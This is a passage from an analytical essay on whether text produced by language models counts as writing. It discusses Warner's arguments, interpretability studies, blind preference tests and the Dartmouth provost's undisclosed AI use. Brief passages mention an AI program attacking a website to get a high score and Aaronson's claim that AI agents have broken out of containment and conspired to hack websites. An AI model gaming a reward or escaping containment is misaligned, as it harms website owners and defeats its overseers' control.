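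LLMs can also find errors without Lean. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He says their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter. His experience is consistent with LLMs being useful but unreliable judges. Warner's claim that they can't judge truth at all is too strong, though he may still be right that they don't care about it.

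The proofs are weaker evidence against Searle's argument. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Searle could sit in his room and check such a proof in Chinese without understanding it. Mathematics is therefore unusual in that anyone can confirm a result by looking only at the form of the symbols.

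Some mathematicians object to AI proofs much as Warner objects to AI writing. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Alexander Gamburd (2026) responds to a proof that OpenAI's agents produced in 88 hours, with 616,000 lines of Lean that no human had yet read in full. He says that proofs used to give mathematicians both assurance that a theorem was true and an explanation of why it was true that others could follow, and that OpenAI supplied only the assurance. He wants nothing to count as mathematics until a human has understood it and can explain it to someone else. Like Warner's definition of writing, this is a proposal about what people should value and accept. The lack of human readers is not evidence about whether the agents understood what they proved.

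### The law professors' blind test

No program can check legal answers the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, because two opposing answers to a legal question can both be good. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contracts professors from fourteen American law schools wrote questions of the kind that students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. The professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and picked the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

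They picked the LLM's answer about 75 percent of the time, and all sixteen preferred the LLMs overall. They flagged 3.5 percent of LLM answers as likely to harm learning, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers. Gemini did nearly as well on hypotheticals, which require applying the law to an invented case (74 percent), as on questions about what a case or code says (77 percent).

Longer answers tended to win, but Salinas and colleagues found that length and other features of style didn't fully explain the LLMs' lead. The professors judged only short answers in one subject, and nobody measured what students learned from them. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how best to use such tools for learning is an open question.

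In the newsletter post *Feedback*, Warner (2026) answered that the study shows only that LLMs can "simulate legal reasoning". He described reasoning as "a human process of weighing evidence and rendering a judgment". If "human" is part of the definition, nothing a machine does could count as reasoning, and premise 4 is true by definition. The professors' choices are some evidence that LLMs reason if reasoning just means weighing evidence.

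His other reply, that answering a question about contract law is different from responding to a student's writing, is much better. For years he gave students detailed comments tied to a list of grading criteria. These helped them earn a decent grade on the next draft but did little for their ability to handle new writing problems. He accepts that LLMs are getting good at such comments, but he came to value feedback as a conversation with a reader who cares. His friend, the novelist Dave Eggers, traces his career to a note on his *Macbeth* paper from a high-school teacher who hoped he would become a writer. The same words from a chatbot would mean less, even if its criticism were better. The book editor Josh Bernoff agrees in *John Warner is right*, and adds that a machine can find a weak passage but can't work out what is motivating the author.

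Warner applies the same argument to peer review, in which scholars assess each other's work before publication. In a 2025 column, he acknowledged experiments in which LLM reviews had similar outcomes to human ones, and asked, "who cares?" He argued that an LLM is nobody's peer, so journals that use one should say so and stop calling the process peer review. In the classroom, he thinks students gain most from giving responses to each other's drafts, because it makes them reflect on their own. That is a good reason for students to keep doing it however well LLMs perform. It is a less convincing reason for journals to keep human reviewers, because journal readers care whether a reviewer catches a false result.

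### Intention

The Anthropic researchers also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise each word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit", both possible rhymes, were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", even though this broke the rhyme. Inserting a new word worked in about 70 percent of the 25 poems they tried.

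So the model represented the final word in advance, and that word influenced the ones before it. The model still produced one token at a time, which shows that Warner can't infer from token prediction that a model doesn't plan. But a plan to end on "rabbit" isn't yet a communicative intention, which is an aim to get an audience to grasp something. The experiment doesn't show that the model wanted anyone to enjoy the rhyme, or that it represented a reader.

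Jack Lindsey, the first author of that study, came a little closer in "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025). He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the internal pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. It seems to have checked its answer against a record of its earlier internal state. People do something similar when they notice a slip of the tongue, though they can usually say what they were trying to tell the listener.

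Cappelen and Dever make the much bolder argument that LLMs have beliefs and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, which they insist are literally true. They then argue that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. They reply to the usual objections by pointing out that people also make mistakes, and that many supposed requirements, such as having a body, are either unnecessary or met by LLMs.

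Critics are likely to reject the first step, because a calculator also "answers" sums and nobody concludes that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that LLMs do far more than calculators, giving coherent answers across thousands of topics. That makes belief a useful explanation of what LLMs do, but Warner wants to know whether they mean anything by what they write. Training for good replies doesn't settle this either. It gives an LLM's output the function of satisfying a reader, but a heart has the function of pumping blood and intends nothing. The evidence for plans inside LLMs is good, but the evidence that they intend to communicate can still be read either way.

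### Feeling

In the Maine address, Warner said that AI cannot "experience" anything and has no desires, dreams or disappointments. This is the least disputed part of his argument. Masley doesn't argue that LLMs have phenomenal consciousness, and Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their case. An LLM's statement that it feels sad is weak evidence that it does, because LLMs learn from a vast amount of text in which people describe their sadness.

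In *Recklessness Abounds*, Warner (2026) ridiculed Anthropic over a *New York Times* report that, as he described it, said the company had lobbied religious scholars to accept that Claude is conscious. His confidence that LLMs feel nothing is a reasonable bet, but he has no proof. There is no agreed test for feeling in a machine, and the lack of a body settles the question only if feeling requires one.

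### Capability and danger

An LLM could fail every part of Warner's test for writing and still prove theorems, give good legal answers, or break into a computer network. None of these tasks requires feelings. A program that attacks a website to get a high score does the same damage whether or not it wants anything.

Warner opened his Maine address by telling the audience that some leaders of AI companies put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. He compared this with a parasite outbreak in lettuce that summer. He had given up lettuce for a month, even though an expert had said that someone who ate tainted lettuce had a less than 1 percent chance of severe illness. He found it strange that the executives continued their work despite a much higher risk, and wondered whether they were sociopaths or whether the warnings were marketing. He then turned to what makes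 people different from AI. In October, Warner wrote that he was "unworried" about the technology itself annihilating humanity but increasingly concerned about the people running the companies.

The lettuce comparison supports precaution, since Warner changed his own behavior over a much smaller risk. He also argued in October that if the companies' leaders thought their models were dangerous and uncontrollable, they would be firebombing their own labs. But in the same post he quoted the writer Dave Karpf on companies with "infinite money" all racing to outdo each other. People in such a race may keep building something they fear because they expect a rival to build it anyway.

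Aaronson (2026) takes the recent evidence more seriously. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved famous mathematical problems. He says all of this has now happened. Warner's claim that AI "is not us" doesn't answer Aaronson's alarm, which depends on what these systems can do and how well people can control them.

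## Can text made with a language model count as writing?

Under the intention claim, a text counts as writing only if a particular mind meant it for an audience. People who count LLM output as writing respond to this condition in different ways. Some hold that a text is writing if readers can use and interpret it, whatever its origin. Others point to the person who instructed the LLM and takes responsibility for the result. A few regard the LLM itself as a writer.

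### Text that readers can interpret

Leif Weatherby, a literary theorist at New York University, argues in *Language Machines* (2025) that LLMs produce real language, meaning included, without having to think, because they learn a vast number of relations between words. He draws on structuralism, a tradition in linguistics that explains a word's meaning by such relations. "Warm" means what it does partly because English also has "hot" and "tepid". He also criticises "remainder humanism", his term for the habit of defining human beings by whatever machines can't yet do.

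Weatherby is a difficult opponent for Warner because he doesn't need to deny premise 4. If he is right, meaning comes with syntax, so "generates syntax" is a misleading description of what a language model does. But Warner could concede this and still reserve the word "writing" for text that somebody meant.

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took a much stricter view in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagined someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker has to decide whether some agent made the marks or they are an accident. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels said, they only resemble words. The two concluded that a text means what its author intended, and that marks without an author mean nothing.

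Warner doesn't go this far, since he grants that ChatGPT produces fluent English. The waves are also a poor model of an LLM, because they leave a stanza by coincidence, while an LLM's reply depends on the question and a vast amount of human text. If waves spelled out "quicksand ahead", a walker who knew where the words came from would have no reason to turn back, but the same warning from an LLM would be worth heeding. Still, being informative isn't enough to make something writing, since tree rings contain information about past droughts and nobody wrote them.

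### What blind comparisons can show

Readers often like LLM prose when they don't know where it came from. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, compared writers with Master of Fine Arts training to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and the models produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers chose between them in pairs. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results for 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges. When the LLMs worked only from a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 percent of the time. The lay judges preferred AI under both conditions.

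AI detectors flagged 97 percent of the passages made by prompting alone but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. In interviews afterwards, expert writers who had preferred the AI passages doubted their own taste and wondered what good writing was.

These were short imitations, and a 450-word passage needs little plot. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that AI fiction still differs from human fiction in its narrative choices after the surface style is removed. But even a perfect score for the LLMs, over whole novels, would not refute Warner. If every taster in a blind test preferred Tang to orange juice, juice companies would have reason to worry, but Tang would still not be orange juice. Warner defines writing by how a text is produced, which a blind comparison deliberately hides from the judges.

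Whether the distinction is worth caring about depends more on how readers react. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people read short stories with a label naming a human author, some with an AI label and some with no label. Their average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect a slight preference, but it found no sign of a strong one. Book buyers may feel differently when they have paid for a human author. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over an estimate that AI had generated about 78 percent of it.

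In *GPT and the Writing Uncanny Valley*, Warner describes how easily he set up a bot to write his *Chicago Tribune* column by asking it for about 600 words in his own voice and style. (The "uncanny valley" is the unease people feel at something almost human.) He worried that markets would embrace automated products that were "demonstrably inferior" but good enough to sell. His bot had only a description to work from, like the prompted models that the experts mostly rejected. A model fine-tuned on all his columns would be a harder test, and *Tribune* readers might even prefer its work. If they did, Warner would have to give up the word "inferior", but he could still say that nobody had written the column.

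### The Dartmouth provost

A columnist's use of AI gave Warner a test case in 2026. That August, Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist and the provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College, published a *Washington Post* column about AI cheating. He argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. On August 26, the news site Semafor reported that Pangram, an AI detector, had flagged the column as AI-written.

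Student journalists then checked his other work. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (September 21, 2026) reported that Pangram rated his 2026 publications a median of 96 percent AI-written. Pangram rated his writing from before ChatGPT as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

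Schnell told the students that he used AI for copyediting, clarity, organization and efficiency, and that it was no substitute for his "intellectual judgment or authorship". Pangram also flagged the email in which he explained this. He replied that he had worked out the email's substance, written a draft, accepted some of the AI's rewording and read the result through. He said he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" in the *Post* column but that the thinking was his own. Refining an argument is more than copyediting, so by his own account the AI contributed somewhat to the content.

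Schnell also said he was fully responsible for any text under his signature. "Indeed, but he didn't write that text," Warner answered on September 24. At best, Warner said, Schnell had replaced writing with "AI-assisted text generation", and the detector's scores suggested that he may have gone on to "fully automated text production". Warner acknowledged that Pangram makes mistakes and that small changes to a text can reverse its result. Given those limits, he was rather too confident in his verdict on the email. If Schnell did write a draft for those particular journalists, at least that draft came from a mind that intended it for an audience.

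The next day Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed a committee of five, including two computer scientists, a linguist and a creative writing professor. She asked it how Schnell had used AI, whether he had followed his publishers' rules, whether he had been honest about it, and whether he had broken Dartmouth policy. The committee reported its findings on October 27 in Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026). It used no AI detectors and concentrated on publications that prohibited AI use or required disclosure, where records showed that Schnell had used AI and he had disclosed it incompletely or not at all. Schnell handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal LLM accounts, and he did not meet the committee.

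The most detailed evidence concerns a paper on chemical kinetics, the study of how fast reactions go. The committee read Schnell's Claude logs and found that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix computer code and generate figures. He asked Claude to write a report on the paper as if it were an expert reviewer. He also gave it the paper's files, told it to make the corrections, and asked for a list of changes to look over. He also had ChatGPT draft a response, then asked Claude whether it would now change anything in its own version.

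Schnell said he had relied on the journal's instructions from before 2025, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When he wrote to the journal in October to correct the record, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude. The committee also found that he had clearly violated the *Post*'s policy by not disclosing his use of AI, had not been forthcoming, and had fallen short of three Dartmouth codes of conduct. It recommended no punishment. On October 28, Beilock announced in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that Schnell had resigned and was leaving the college, and said this was his decision. Palmer (2026) reported in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* that faculty leaders had been due to hold a no-confidence vote on Schnell within two weeks.

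The committee was judging disclosure, honesty and policy, and did not need to define writing. One of the codes it applied, Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Principle* (2024), calls for integrity, honesty and respect from everyone at the college in scholarship and creative work. If Schnell had listed every use of ChatGPT and Claude, he could have met the journal's disclosure rule, but Warner would still have denied that Schnell wrote the text. A chemist who types every word of her paper but lets Claude draw an undeclared figure may break such a rule, even though nobody would doubt that she wrote the paper. The committee's main finding was that Schnell had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing". The phrase "his writing" literally treats the text as Schnell's, but it is weak evidence that the committee had a view on Warner's question.

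### Directing a text and answering for it

The sociologist Anne Hendershott (2026) defends Schnell in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, arguing that AI worked for him as an editor and not as an author. She compares it to the copy editor of her own ninth book, who corrected dates and footnotes, rewrote some sentences and cut clichés, but left the ideas hers. She distinguishes "outsourcing thought" from "refining expression", and says that nothing on the public record suggests AI supplied Schnell's expertise, findings or judgment.

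The comparison works well for light editing, and Warner has no obvious reason to treat a comma added by Claude differently from one added by a colleague. It works less well for the chemistry paper, because copy editors don't fix code, generate figures or act as mock reviewers. Hendershott also assumes that thinking can be separated from wording, which Warner disputes. If writers find out what they think by choosing words, someone who hands over the wording also hands over some of the thinking. How much depends on the text. A chemist may have settled her result before she starts writing, while a columnist may still be working out an opinion.

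Other academics have defended their AI-assisted work by pointing to their own contribution. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, describes Zvezdelina Stankova, a Berkeley mathematician whose essay Pangram rated 33 percent AI-generated. Stankova said she had used AI only for editing, and that people had spent several hundred hours on the essay, about 80 of them hers. Nicholas Polson, a statistician at the University of Chicago, used an LLM to help produce hundreds of papers in 2026 and maintains that it only enhanced his pursuit of original ideas. He may have directed them all, but hundreds of papers in under nine months is several a week, so he can't have spent anything close to 80 hours on each.

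Taking responsibility doesn't make someone the writer either. A newspaper's editor answers for every article in it and may have written none of them. Readers learn from a signature whom to blame for a mistake, but they usually want more from it. Tawnya Means, a consultant on AI in higher education, told Palmer that people think of writing as "a window into someone's mind". They can therefore feel deceived by undisclosed AI text even when every statement in it is true and the signer agrees with all of it.

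Someone who directs a model in detail has a better claim to authorship. Reviewing Warner's book, Seng (2025, *Book review*) agrees with him that programs like ChatGPT have no intentions. But she says that he generalises from literary and academic writing, the kinds he knows, and overlooks what people contribute through "clever prompts". Her criticism that he generalises is fair, because his description of writing as a fully embodied experience fits a novel better than an instruction manual.

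Her point about prompts depends on how much the prompt contains. Suppose one man asks an LLM for "a letter to my neighbor's widow" and signs the result. Another gives it 300 words about the neighbor, including how he lent out his ladder and never asked for it back, and rejects three drafts for sounding too solemn. The second man has decided nearly everything the widow will learn from the letter. In Warner's words, he is "acting to intentionally communicate a message", and he has thought and felt a good deal. But he had already written 300 words to the LLM, and those might have made a better letter.

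The US Copyright Office similarly asks whether a person had enough creative control over the text, and it concluded in 2025 that prompts alone don't normally give that control.

Some people direct LLMs at great length to make text that only they intend to read. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta and Antoniak (2026) studied more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved making fiction. A small number of heavy users dominated, some of whom repeatedly asked for variations on the same story. Gupta and Antoniak call such a person a "solipsistic reader-writer", who both produces and consumes the fiction. Having no other reader doesn't disqualify these stories as writing, or Warner would have to exclude private diaries. But unlike a diarist, who chooses her words, someone who asks for the same story with a different ending is mostly choosing what to read next.

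### Where the line falls

The intention claim can be read in two ways. On a loose reading, a text is writing if somebody adopts it and means it. On a strict reading, the person's aim has to shape the text as she makes it. The loose reading proves too much. A woman who buys a birthday card with a printed verse and signs it means every word, but she did not write the verse. Warner needs the strict reading, and his definition points that way when it describes text that comes from a mind "acting" to communicate. The strict reading gives these results:

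| Text | Who decided what it would tell readers | Who chose the words | Is it writing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghostwritten speech | The speaker and the ghostwriter | The ghostwriter | Yes, by the ghostwriter |
| Form letter | A clerk, once | The same clerk | Yes, once; the rest is copying |
| Heavily edited AI draft | The LLM, then the editor | Both | Partly |
| Vanderbilt's condolence message | Staff, in outline | Mostly ChatGPT | Barely |

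A speaker who delivers a ghostwritten speech adopts it, as the woman adopts the verse. Replacing the ghostwriter with an LLM does not change the speaker's sincerity, but it removes the only person who had worked out how to put the message to that audience.

When a bank sends 10,000 customers the same reminder, it sends copies of something a clerk wrote. If it has an LLM compose a different reminder for each customer, the letters may suit their readers far better, but less of their text would count as writing under Warner's argument.

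A model's draft edited by a person is the hardest case, because counting the changed words doesn't settle it. An editor can replace 500 of a draft's 600 words and keep its thesis and the order of its points. *StoryScope* suggests why this matters, since in fiction the larger choices can still reveal a machine's involvement when the style doesn't. Another editor might change only 50 words but reverse the conclusion after a week of thought, and a detector's percentage can't show this difference.

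Unlike Schnell, the Vanderbilt staff who sent the condolence message after the Michigan State shooting disclosed their use of ChatGPT, in a note at the end, but students were still offended. The staff presumably did want to console people, so on the loose reading the message counts as writing. Warner objects that ChatGPT let them address the tragedy without grappling with it. This explains the offense well, because much of the value of a condolence is that someone stopped to think about the loss. Few people want that kind of thought from a social media caption. When The Dartmouth (2026) reported that Dartmouth staff were trying out Claude for captions, the college responded that at least two people review every post, which seems enough for a caption.

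Warner often writes as though a text either is writing or isn't, but his criteria are matters of degree. People can put more or less thought into a text, and their aims can shape more or less of it. His own terms for Schnell's work form a scale from writing through assisted generation to full automation. In a line from the book that Seng quotes, he also says that "if nothing is felt when we are writing" we miss an opportunity. That implies that people can write without feeling anything, which contradicts the process claim. A scale would describe the edited draft and the carefully prompted letter much better than a single dividing line. But Warner would have to give up the simple verdict that Schnell "didn't write that text" and say how much of it Schnell wrote.

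### The LLM as the writer

Cappelen and Dever, who argue that LLMs have intentions, come closest to defending the view that an LLM is itself a writer. On their approach, "Claude wrote a letter to my landlord" can be literally true. Suppose a tenant requests such a letter, and the model asks how long the heating has been off, points out that two of her dates conflict, leaves out a threat that might antagonise the landlord too early, and moves the repair request to the top. If a human assistant did this, we would say he was trying to get the landlord to understand something and act on it. Cappelen and Dever can say that the same explanation applies to the model. If so, the model has a communicative intention, and the intention claim doesn't prevent it from counting as a writer.

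Warner would answer that there is no particular mind here. In another passage Seng quotes, he calls ChatGPT "a literal averaging of intelligences". That poorly describes a model fine-tuned to sound like one novelist, though such a model imitates her style without having lived her life. It is also unclear what the writer would be, since the same weights produce thousands of letters at once. The candidates include the weights, the single conversation and the character called Claude. This difficulty concerns how to identify the writer more than whether anyone wrote the letter. Five people wrote the Dartmouth report, and readers don't need to know who contributed which sentence.

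The process claim is harder for Cappelen and Dever to answer, because they don't argue that LLMs feel. They would also have to argue that writing doesn't require feeling, which is plausible for a letter about heating.

Courts have dealt only with a legal version of the question. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his image-making program as the author of a picture, and a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The court did not decide whether a machine can make a picture or write a letter.

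Schnell would gain nothing if Cappelen and Dever were right, because Hendershott's defense depends on Claude being a tool or, at most, an editor. If Claude is a writer, the chemistry paper had an uncredited second writer.
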